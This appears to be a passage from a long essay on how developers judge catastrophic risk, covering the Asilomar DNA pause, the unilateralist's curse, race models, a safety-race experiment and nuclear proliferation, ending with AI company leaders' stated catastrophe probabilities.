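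In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their own research because it might be dangerous. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to other DNA, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Berg planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the altered bacteria could escape and spread, and persuaded him not to. In 1974 a committee that Berg chaired for the National Academy of Sciences asked biologists everywhere to suspend certain experiments, and they did, although many disagreed with the request.

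The following year, scientists, lawyers and officials met at Asilomar in California. They decided that most of the research could resume under strict rules but that the most dangerous experiments should not go ahead. The National Institutes of Health then made similar rules a condition of its funding. The feared epidemics never happened, and the authorities gradually relaxed the rules. In 2007, Berg said that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks", but that caution had been sensible because they had no data.

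Berg gave a slightly different account in 2015, saying that the committee's members had really believed the experiments carried little or no risk, but that nobody could say the risk was zero. If so, their best estimate of p was about right, and they held back because they were unsure of it. That resembles Hill's cautious rule, which requires more confidence when the stakes are high. It also fits Pauker and Kassirer's advice to run a test when the result could change the decision. Waiting did fairly little harm, since biologists lost some time but no enemy was about to use the technique against them. Compton and Oppenheimer, by contrast, believed they were in a race with Germany.

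The safe record does not prove that the early fears were unreasonable, because the strict rules that laboratories followed at first may have prevented accidents. But the research stayed safe as the rules loosened, which suggests that the original danger was small.

### What a fair sample would need

*Challenger* and Castle Bravo are famous because they went wrong, and choosing cases for that reason can make anyone look overconfident. Suppose 1,000 teams each correctly put the chance of disaster at 1%. About ten of their projects will end in disaster. A historian who studies only those ten will find teams that were 99% sure of avoiding disaster, and may wrongly conclude that builders can't judge risk.

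To get a fair sample, a researcher would list every project of a certain kind, such as every nuclear test in a given period, and include each one whose builders had recorded a risk estimate beforehand. The researcher would then add up the predicted risks and compare the total with the number of disasters. If 200 projects had an average stated risk of 1 in 1,000, there should be about 0.2 disasters. Four disasters would be strong evidence of overconfidence, but zero would prove little, because there would be a 13% chance of that result even if the true risk were ten times as high.

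No realistic sample of outcomes would be large enough to test estimates of the smallest risks. The atmosphere was almost as likely to survive the Trinity test if the risk of igniting it was 1% as if it was three in a million, so its survival is very weak evidence for the lower figure. Physicists know that the wartime calculation was sound because they later measured the reaction. Researchers may therefore learn more by checking the parts of an estimate that they can measure, such as yields, component failure rates and the width of the stated ranges. Operation Castle, the test series that included Bravo, would be a good place to start because the bombs' designers predicted yields in advance. According to Sonicbomb, two of the bombs exploded with more than twice the predicted force, while Koon fell well short.

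The sample should also record who made each estimate, whether they stood to gain from going ahead, and whether they meant the figure for colleagues or for the public. It would still miss many cases of excessive caution, because when builders abandon a project they think too dangerous, nobody finds out whether they were right. If biologists had not resumed the research, Berg's committee could not have learned that it had been too worried.

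## When the least cautious developer decides for everyone

Even if most developers of a dangerous technology judge it well, one developer can be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the most extreme developer's judgement matters more than the average. Developers who all want what is best for everyone may estimate a project's value differently, and the most optimistic of them goes ahead. Developers who agree on the odds may still differ in their risk attitudes, and the one who values winning most can lead the others to lower their safety to its level. Better information helps when developers' estimates differ, but not when their risk attitudes do.

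### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers could each release a technology that would affect everyone. Its true value to the world is −1, so nobody should release it, but none of them knows this. Each independently estimates the value, and the estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each developer releases the technology if her estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than +1 and happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 58%.

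Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. If each of N developers would independently make the mistake of going ahead with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.16, that chance is about 50% with four developers and 97% with twenty.

Nobody in the example is selfish, reckless or biased. The average of the five estimates would be a good guide, since it would be above zero only about 1% of the time. But the highest estimate is typically 1.16 above the true value, and the developer who made it decides for everyone.

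Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example, but are less sure about another. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

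The curse also applies to vetoes, which can restrain a bold leader but also stop projects that would have done good. If five bodies can each veto a project whose true value is +1, at least one will wrongly block it 58% of the time. When anyone may act alone, good projects almost always go ahead, since all five developers would wrongly reject this one only about once in 10,000 times.

These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. If everyone relied on the same flawed study and made the same error, the chance of a wrong release would stay at 16% however many developers there were. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* applies the curse to AI and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence. Probably far fewer had the resources to succeed, and those that did used similar methods, so there are fewer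 independent judgements than projects.

### Learning from other people's restraint

Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, called the winner's curse. The bidder with the highest estimate wins, so the winner tends to pay too much. A sensible bidder therefore works out what the item would be worth if everyone else had valued it less, and bids accordingly. Likewise, a developer should ask what her project is worth assuming everyone else considered it and held back.

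Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for a case in which both the true values of projects and the errors in developers' estimates follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A lone developer should go ahead if her estimate is above zero. With two developers, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

The figure of 0.54 comes from considering one of two developers who makes exactly that estimate. Most projects are worth about zero, so a high estimate is probably partly luck, and from hers alone she should expect a true value of 0.27. If she also assumes that the other developer's estimate was below 0.54, the expected value falls to zero, and she has no reason to prefer going ahead.

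The correction prevents many harmful releases but few beneficial ones. When four developers use the cutoff of 1, the chance that at least one releases a technology worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. For a technology worth +1, the chance falls only from almost 100% to 94%.

An overprecise developer corrects too little, because she sees less reason to doubt her own estimate when others hold back. If two developers believed errors were half as large as they really are, they would calculate a cutoff of 0.28 instead of 0.54. A developer who was certain of her own estimate would attribute the others' restraint to their mistakes and not correct at all.

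People often miss this kind of inference even when nothing suggests that they are overprecise. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports results from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which buyers made offers to a seller who knew more about the item's value than they did. Buyers should have considered what the seller's acceptance would reveal. In one version, the correct bid was about 3.00, but buyers bid 3.78 on average. In another, the correct bid was about 1.00, but they bid only 0.74. When acceptance revealed nothing that should change the bid, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the correct 2.00. The buyers seem to have ignored what they could have learned from the seller's behaviour, and were not bold in general.

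### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who want to serve the common good and could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The most obvious way to counter the curse is to share evidence and discuss it. But developers may not know who the others are, may still disagree afterwards, or may be deciding whether to release the very information they would have to share. Calculating a cutoff for acting alone is also hard, because a developer would need to know how many others there are and how accurate everyone's estimates are.

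Developers could instead keep their own opinions but let the group decide. In the example with five developers, a majority vote would lower the chance of a mistaken release from 58% to 3%. Even letting the tallest developer decide would lower it to 16%, because height has nothing to do with optimism. A developer who can't arrange a vote can try to imagine how one would go.

It is less clear who should vote. People who thought the technology was a bad idea may never have learned to build it, so a vote among those who can build it could favour going ahead. Everyone the technology would affect may also have a claim to vote. Leaving the decision to national laws could recreate the unilateralist's curse between countries, since the country with the most favourable view would allow what the others had banned.

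The main objection is that people who defied the majority have often done good. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. The published version discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues presumably thought this was wrong. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, adds Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who championed handwashing, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It argues that dissenters already face punishment and strong pressure to conform, so a further rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress.

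Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies were so hostile to dissent that the curse brought independent action closer to the right level. Both replies are plausible, but neither shows whether people today act alone too often or too rarely.

A commenter on the essay made the better point that the curse applies to people who share goals, and Galileo and the Church did not. Many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that leaking them would do harm. It also matters whether a mistake can be corrected. Hospitals could have stopped handwashing if it had failed, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe.

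Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often keep the curse under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. The curse matters most where such safeguards are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated industries and new technologies. When companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, for example, governments had no effective way to control pollution. The principle of conformity is therefore much more persuasive for a technology that could cause a catastrophe than for ordinary science.

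### A race at the pace of the most reckless player

Sharing information won't help if developers already agree on the odds but want different things. Polborn modelled this situation in 2025, opening with the example of the wartime fear of igniting the atmosphere. Each of N players chooses how far to loosen the restraints on its technology, x. A higher x makes the technology more powerful but more dangerous. At some unknown level of x, the technology would cause a catastrophe that strikes everyone. F(x) is the probability that a given x is high enough to cause it. If x_max is the highest x that any player chooses, the chance of catastrophe is F(x_max).

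If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. Player i wins with probability

x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α),

where α is the decisiveness of the race. A player whose x is 10% higher than that of its only rival wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30.

Catastrophe is worth −1 to every player and losing safely is worth 0. Winning is worth π, the player's prize valuation. A π of 0.1 means that catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. In the builder's formula, π is B/L, so a player who was sure to win would accept a risk of up to π/(1 + π), or about 9%. Player i's expected payoff is

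[1 − F(x_max)] × (chance of winning) × π_i − F(x_max).

All players end up equally loose, even if they value the prize differently. The loosest player's choice determines the danger, so a more restrained player can loosen to the same level without adding any risk. This improves its chance of winning, so it gains even if its π is tiny.

Loosening restraint beyond the common level adds risk, so only a player that values the prize enough will do it. The player with the highest π is the first to find it worthwhile, and the others then catch up. A common level of restraint can therefore last only if that player doesn't want to loosen further. If one of two players has a π of 0.1 and the other has 0.01, they end up as loose as if both had a π of 0.1.

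When all players are level, a player that loosens by 1% raises its chance of winning by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. The most reckless player weighs this gain against the extra danger. At the safest level that can last,

(N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N) = E,

where π is the most reckless player's valuation and E is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x_max rises by 1%. If the risk rises in proportion to x_max, E equals P/(1 − P), where P is the chance of catastrophe. With π = 0.1 and α = 3, the left side is 1/14 for two players, which makes P 1/15. For three players it is 1/15.5, which makes P 1/16.5.

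| Players | Chance of catastrophe, α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Two players who each have a π of 0.1 would both regret this outcome. When α is 3, each has an expected payoff of 14/15 × 0.05 − 1/15 = −0.02, which is worse than losing safely. If both had stayed completely safe, each would have had an even chance of the prize, for an expected payoff of 0.05. But a player that tightened its restraints alone would face the same risk with less chance of winning.

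The table also shows the best case, because Polborn assumes that players will settle on the safest level that can last, as they would if they moved one after another. A race with no restraint can last too, since no player gains by being careful if everyone else has dropped all restraint.

In this model, changing who is in charge can reduce the risk only if it makes the least cautious player more cautious. With two players and an α of 3, lowering the highest π from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the risk from 6.7% to 3.5%. A high π may come from larger stakes rather than a taste for danger.

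Developers can race to disaster merely because they suspect each other of being reckless. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop developing a technology for good. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but fears that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If this fear is strong enough, both firms keep going until disaster strikes, even if both are sensible. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can make matters worse at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop.

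### Do more competitors make a race more dangerous?

In Polborn's model, two is the most dangerous number of players. A single developer has nobody to beat and can keep every precaution. As the number grows beyond two, a player gains less from relaxing its precautions slightly, because doing so is less likely to put it ahead of every rival. Most of the expected harm to the player stays the same, because a catastrophe is just as bad for it however many others die. The result holds for any π up to 1, the value at which a player would accept a coin flip between the prize and catastrophe.

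Most other race models give the opposite result, including one that Polborn later helped to write. In that model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed, whereas in Polborn's earlier model safety uses no resources.

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues model, adding teams never reduces the danger if every team knows all the teams' capabilities or if no team knows any. If each team knows only its own, the effect depends on how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. In one example, each team values a rival's success half as much as its own (an enmity of 0.5). When capabilities range from 0 to 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%. When they range from 0 to 5, it lowers the chance from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely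 weak.

Gan shows that the effect of adding a laboratory to the race depends on whether it brings hazard of its own. In the main version of the model, the total hazard at a given pace of research stays the same however many laboratories there are. As laboratories are added, each bears less of the hazard it creates and has more rivals to beat, so all of them race harder. With three laboratories, each will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers the accumulated hazard (roughly, the expected number of catastrophes) by at least 0.083. With a fourth, the minimum reduction rises to 0.106. If each laboratory instead brings a fixed amount of hazard, the minimum with four is only about 0.080, so each is slightly more willing to slow down than with three. But the fourth laboratory also adds a source of danger, and in Gan's examples the total risk still rises.

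Polborn's players, by contrast, all face the same unknown limit, so three equally loose players are no more dangerous than two. This assumption is reasonable when the danger is a fact of nature, such as whether air can burn, but it fits AI less well because each developer can make its own mistakes. If players as loose as those in the α = 3 column each had a separate chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 13% with two players and 17% with three. These figures are rough, since players would choose different levels if their risks were separate.

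Competition can also make developers wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that some firms deploy AI too early because they want an advantage, while others wait to learn from their rivals' experience. Waiting to learn makes sense only if the firm could survive a rival's failure, a possibility Polborn's model rules out.

Polborn's comparison also keeps the highest π fixed as players join. If two players have a π of 0.1 and α is 3, a third player makes the race more dangerous if their π is above one-ninth (about 0.11). A newcomer with a π of 0.15 raises the risk from 6.7% to 8.7%. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them values winning this much. Reducing their number can still increase the risk, depending on who leaves. If the newcomer drops out, the risk returns to 6.7%, but if one of the two more cautious players does, it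 rises to 9.5%.

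## Do personal traits or race position lead to unsafe choices?

Replacing the most reckless developer makes a race safer only if the successor stays more cautious. If falling behind a rival would make almost anyone cut corners, the successor may soon act like the developer who left. Researchers have studied this question by running small races between volunteers and by comparing national leaders who sought nuclear weapons with those who did not.

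### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and had them play in pairs, each running a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

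Unsafe development also earned 1.4 points more than Safe development in each round, whatever the rival did. Its drawback was a possible setback at the end, which cost a player everything earned in the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. These are the average earnings of a player who makes the same choice in all nine rounds:

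| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

In the 10% race, playing Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does. In the other two races, a player who must stick to one choice does best by matching the rival, and two Safe players earn far more than two Unsafe ones. A player can earn even more by playing Unsafe once against a rival who always plays Safe, which puts the player half a step ahead for the rest of the race. At the 60% maximum, this move carries a risk of about 7% and earns about 103 points on average.

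Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% risk than at 60%, and that players' choices in a separate lottery would predict how they played. The first prediction was reasonable. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) had modelled a short race with the same speeds and found that safe play should win out only when the risk is above about 78%.

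Neither prediction held. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%. At 90%, two Unsafe players could expect to earn about an eighth of what two Safe players would.

After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This was significantly higher than in the other two versions in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for players' age, sex, nationality and lottery choice. South Africans made up 69% of players in the 10% version, compared with 23% and 43% in the others. The evidence that players responded to the level of risk is therefore weak.

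### Why the lottery predicted so little

Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles on a coin flip. The safest paid 28 points for certain, and the riskiest paid either 2 or 70. People who chose riskier gambles were, if anything, slightly less likely to play Unsafe. The margin of error is small enough to rule out a strong link. If people who chose the safest gamble played Unsafe 58% of the time, those who chose the riskiest would have done so between about 48% and 64% of the time.

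Risk attitude may have a stronger effect than its weak link with the lottery choice suggests. One choice worth at most £1.40 is a poor measure of how much risk a person accepts, and the same person might choose differently a week later. If only a quarter of the variation in lottery choices reflected lasting differences between people, the estimated effect would be about a quarter of the true one.

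The race also gave risk attitudes little chance to affect choices. At the 60% maximum risk, a player whose rival always plays Unsafe can play Safe for a certain 5 points or so, or play Unsafe for a 40% chance of 68. Even quite cautious people would take the gamble. At 90%, however, the gamble is a 10% chance of 68, which is worth only slightly more on average than the certain points, so anyone who dislikes risk should play Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore expected the lottery to predict behaviour best in the 90% race, but it did not predict behaviour there either.

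### Following the rival

With both predictions refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The strongest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, the rival's previous choice had a coefficient of 0.863, so the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. For example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe choice would choose it 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. The player's own previous choice had a coefficient of only 0.022.

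In the 60% and 90% races, a calm player trying to earn the most money would roughly copy the rival, so copying doesn't require fear or a taste for danger.

The size of the effect depends on the method. The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play. The coefficient is 0.282 in this regression, just missing statistical significance at the 5% level, and 0.640 in a comparable version of the other regression. The planned regression may understate the effect, because it treats two players who have drawn each other into Unsafe play as a pair that was always inclined that way. The other may overstate it, because a rival's last move can be a reply to the player's own earlier moves.

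Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later, with a coefficient of 0.291, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing it to 57%. When the regression also accounts for both players' choices in the previous round and who was ahead, the coefficient falls to 0.217 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. Players make their first choice before the rival has done anything, so it must reflect something they brought to the race, such as boldness, a reading of the rules or a guess about the rival. People seemed to differ in ways the lottery did not detect.

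### Falling behind

The title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* overstates the experiment's evidence. In a regression that assumes a player's lead or deficit always has the same effect, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe (coefficient 0.106 per step, not significant at the 5% level). This result may be misleading because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who favour it.

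The full regression therefore lets the effect of position depend on what both players did in the previous round. It does this with interaction terms, which are extra coefficients that apply only when two or more conditions hold together. The basic coefficient for being one step further ahead is −0.296, and it applies when both players have just played Safe. If the player has just played Unsafe, another 0.466 must be added, which reverses the direction. Adding the right terms for each case gives these results for a player who would choose Unsafe half the time if the race were level:

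| Previous round | Coefficient per step ahead | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.296 | 57% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 52% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 46% |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.205 | 45% |

So being behind seems to encourage players who have been playing Safe to switch, but not players who are already playing Unsafe. Even the result in the first row is weak. Its coefficient is barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. Researchers who examine many patterns after the fact will find some results this strong by chance. The tendency to follow the rival is much less likely to be due to chance.

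Players who were behind had another reason to choose Unsafe under the rules. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could collect the extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. By contrast, a real laboratory in second place can still have an accident.

### From the experiment to real races

A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk. When developers share the risk, playing Safe no longer protects them from a rival's accident, which makes it less attractive. But some people who would gamble with their own £2 would hesitate to endanger others. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

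As in List and Mason's experiment with executives, the small stakes probably make differences in risk attitude look less important than they are. The participants, whose average age was 28, had not gone through the careers and promotion contests that select bold leaders. Every participant also faced a rival, so the experiment can't show how much safer their choices would have been without one.

Earlier experiments on contests give more support to the idea that people take more risk when they fall behind. In *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) had 657 finance professionals and 432 students make investment decisions. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when they were competing for rank, and also when their pay depended on it. Under the same conditions, students took more risk only when their pay depended on rank. A ranking alone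 changed the behaviour only of the professionals, who had chosen a competitive field or spent years in it.

In experiments on patent races, where players pay for research and the first to finish wins a prize, players who fall behind don't generally try harder. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a theory which predicted that leaders would invest more than followers. It found limited support for the theory overall, and leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found results closer to theory. Its 94 participants chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each round, and in the longer races tied players averaged 1.65, leaders 1.47 and followers 0.84.

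These results are compatible with the AI race experiment. Research costs money whether or not it succeeds, so a player who expects to lose saves money by giving up, while cutting corners on safety costs nothing at the time. A developer who falls behind may therefore spend less on research and still take more risks. Cooperation may also break down in close races. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo in which players who started even were more willing to cooperate than players who did not, but stopped cooperating as they neared the finish.

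### Former rebels and the bomb

Researchers can't randomly assign national leaders to a technology race, but they can study records of leaders' lives before taking office. In *When Leaders Matter* (2013; published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2015), Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied 1,322 leaders who held power between 1945 and 2000. They counted a leader as a former rebel if he or she had tried to overthrow a government before taking office, whether by force, like Mao Zedong, or peacefully, like Jawaharlal Nehru.

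By their count, 41 leaders in 16 countries tried to build nuclear weapons, and 29 of the 41 were former rebels. Former rebels make up only about 36% of the data, which has one entry per leader per year. Except for Britain and the United States, every country that sought the bomb had a former rebel in charge for at least part of that time.

After adjusting for other influences, Fuhrmann and Horowitz estimate that a leader who was once a rebel has nearly a 25% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with about 4% for a leader in the same circumstances who was never a rebel, an increase of 542%. Both percentages are for a leader who has not yet spent a year in office without a weapons programme. The chance falls quickly after that, and leaders were pursuing nuclear weapons in only about 3% of all entries.

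Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest two reasons for the link. People who have fought for their country's independence, or for control of its government, may value independence more and trust allies less. They may also accept more risk, since they have already risked death by rebelling, and a nuclear programme can bring sanctions or an attack like those on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The second reason includes something closer to overconfidence, because rebels who reach high office have usually seen an unlikely effort succeed. In the builder's formula, a former rebel might have a larger B, a greater tolerance for risk or a lower p. Fuhrmann and Horowitz acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how much each reason contributes.

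The link between rebel leaders and nuclear weapons programmes remained after Fuhrmann and Horowitz adjusted for recent civil war, how the leader came to power, how democratic the country was, its wealth and trade, its number of neighbours and its alliances. These adjustments matter because dangerous circumstances could produce both. A country that has just been through a war or an occupation will have many former fighters to choose its leaders from, and good reason to want a deterrent. The link also remained when they studied only decisions to start a programme, and when they looked only at leaders who had come to power by regular means.

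The study's most demanding test compared leaders of the same country, which removes influences that stay constant within a country. The link between having been a rebel and seeking the bomb was, if anything, stronger. But this test uses only 621 of the 6,949 entries, because it has to drop countries that never sought the bomb. It also can't remove influences that change over time. For example, a new state's founders are often former rebels and often govern during its most dangerous years, while their successors may inherit both a safer country and a finished deterrent. David Ben-Gurion in Israel could fit this pattern as well as the theory about rebels.

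France and Yugoslavia supply 14 of the 29 former rebels, which is another reason for caution. France changed prime ministers so often in the 1950s that one continuing programme accounts for seven leaders on the list, several of whom were coded as rebels for what they did in the Second World War. Fuhrmann and Horowitz got similar results when they excluded the two countries, and also when they excluded Charles de Gaulle, Ben-Gurion and others whose forces resembled regular armies.

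### Fear, pride and national identity

The political scientist Jacques Hymans explained leaders' choices by how they see their nation. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), he sorted leaders on two dimensions, which *Who Pursues the Bomb?* (Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues, 2024) calls solidarity and status. On solidarity, a leader may see other countries as opponents in a fair contest ("sportsmanlike") or as enemies ("oppositional"). On status, a leader may see the nation as at least equal to other countries ("nationalist") or as below them ("subaltern"). Hymans argued that leaders who are both oppositional and nationalist are the most likely to want the bomb, because they combine fear with pride.

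This theory is mainly about what leaders value and believe. Fear makes life without the bomb seem more dangerous, and pride makes having it more attractive. An oppositional nationalist who is quite averse to risk might therefore still build a bomb, if going without one seemed riskier.

Hymans based the theory on detailed histories of Argentina, Australia, France and India. Such histories can show how a leader reasoned, which statistics on 1,322 leaders can't, but four countries are too few to show how often the theory holds. Matsuura and colleagues also ask where such beliefs come from. If a leader is fearful because a neighbour is a real threat, identity may explain little that the threat doesn't. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that rebellion could be one source of oppositional nationalism. If so, their theory and Hymans's partly describe the same people.

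Matsuura and colleagues' own results support the idea that specific beliefs matter. Leaders who had studied in Western countries with nuclear weapons were more likely than others to pursue such weapons, but less likely to pursue chemical or biological ones. If studying abroad just attracted bold people, these leaders should have been more likely to pursue all three. The researchers think the students saw the benefits of nuclear weapons firsthand and absorbed a strong taboo against the other two kinds. However, some leaders' educational histories remain unconfirmed, and people who can afford to study at Oxford or Harvard differ from other future leaders in many ways.

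### Threats, allies and countries that abstained

Many political scientists doubt that leaders' personalities matter much. The traditional view is that states seek nuclear weapons when they face serious threats, and that different leaders would make much the same choice in the same position. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's own results give this view some support. Each additional neighbouring country raised the odds of pursuing the bomb by about 25%, and states involved in more military disputes were also more likely to pursue it. A defence pact with a nuclear superpower lowered the odds by almost four-fifths.

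Fuhrmann and Horowitz say that most of these effects are small compared with that of having been a rebel, but their comparison favors their theory. They compare the whole difference between a rebel and a non-rebel with a typical difference (one standard deviation) in the other factors. When both are measured in standard deviations, civilian nuclear cooperation, for example, has nearly as large an effect as rebel experience. Four more cooperation agreements, about one standard deviation, multiply the odds of pursuing the bomb by about 2.4. One standard deviation of rebel experience, about half the gap between a rebel and a non-rebel, multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

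Countries that could have built the bomb but chose not to are an important test for both sides. West Germany, Japan and Turkey all had reasons to fear the Soviet Union, so if threats alone determined the choice, more countries would have built the bomb. American protection is the usual explanation for their restraint. Fuhrmann and Horowitz point out that Japan's leaders since the 1950s had no rebel experience, and neither did Helmut Schmidt, who became West Germany's chancellor in 1974. In their model, the chance of a West German weapons programme is 28% under Schmidt and 76% under a former rebel. The second figure is an extrapolation to a hypothetical leader of a country that never built the bomb.

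The same problem affects the three former Soviet republics that gave up the nuclear weapons on their territory in the 1990s. Leonid Kravchuk in Ukraine, Stanislav Shushkevich in Belarus and Nursultan Nazarbayev in Kazakhstan had never been rebels, which fits the theory. But all three led new states that needed foreign recognition and money, and those needs may explain the decision just as well.

Cases where a leader's traits and circumstances would lead us to expect different choices are more informative. France and South Korea both had American protection but sought the bomb under leaders who had been rebels. De Gaulle insisted that a nation's defence "can only be a national defense", and South Korea's Park Chung-hee wrote that his country should not rely too heavily on the United States. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who said that Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to get the bomb, had never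 been a rebel. He started Pakistan's programme in 1972, just after the country lost a war to India.

Even former rebels usually did not pursue nuclear weapons. Leaders were pursuing them in 214 of the entries in the data, and former rebels account for about 2,400 entries. Even if all 214 belonged to former rebels, they would have had no weapons programme in more than 90% of their entries. A rebel past is a useful warning sign, but most leaders who have one will never seek nuclear weapons.

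### How much each explains

In the race experiment, the immediate situation predicted players' choices better than personal traits did, but neither predicted them well. Fernández Domingos and Han report a measure of fit that is 0 when a regression does no better than assuming an average rate for everyone, and values between 0.2 and 0.4 count as excellent. A regression using age, sex, nationality, lottery choice and the level of risk scores 0.006. Adding the previous round's choices and the players' positions raises this to 0.039. Almost all of the variation in choices therefore remains unexplained, and some of it may come from unmeasured traits.

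Leaders' backgrounds predict much more in the nuclear data than the lottery did in the experiment. This may be partly because having joined a rebellion reveals more about a person than one bet on a coin flip, and partly because both players in the experiment could see the score and the exact risk. Leaders deciding whether to build a bomb have to guess what their rivals intend and whether their allies would fight for them, so personality and experience have more room to influence the decision. But leaders with different backgrounds may also have faced different circumstances that the nuclear data don't capture, so the true effect of background may be smaller than it looks.

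Traits may matter mostly by changing how people respond to a situation. Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that alliances with a superpower seemed to discourage leaders from seeking nuclear weapons, unless those leaders were former rebels. In Kirchler and colleagues' experiment, a ranking with no money at stake influenced finance professionals but not students. If this pattern is general, a security guarantee or an agreement to slow down will restrain some leaders much more than others, even when they all face the same rival.

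The effects of traits and situation are also hard to separate in a race because one player's traits become part of the other's situation. If a bold player opens with Unsafe and a cautious rival copies her for the rest of the race, the rival's Unsafe choices will appear in a regression as effects of the situation. Yet the race might have stayed safe if both players had been cautious. Replacing a reckless leader could therefore reduce the danger by more than the weak link between traits and choices suggests, provided it happens before others start to follow.

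## Leaders of AI companies and the public

Several people who run AI companies, or lead safety research at them, have publicly put a probability on catastrophe and kept building. Outsiders usually have to guess how dangerous a leader thinks a hazardous technology is, but here they know roughly what p some of these people have in mind, and can ask which of the four views explains why they go ahead anyway.

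### What the leaders' figures mean

Three of the most quoted figures describe different outcomes:

| Person | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI (February 2025) | Human "annihilation" by AI | Not stated | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (September 2026) | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | More than 10% |

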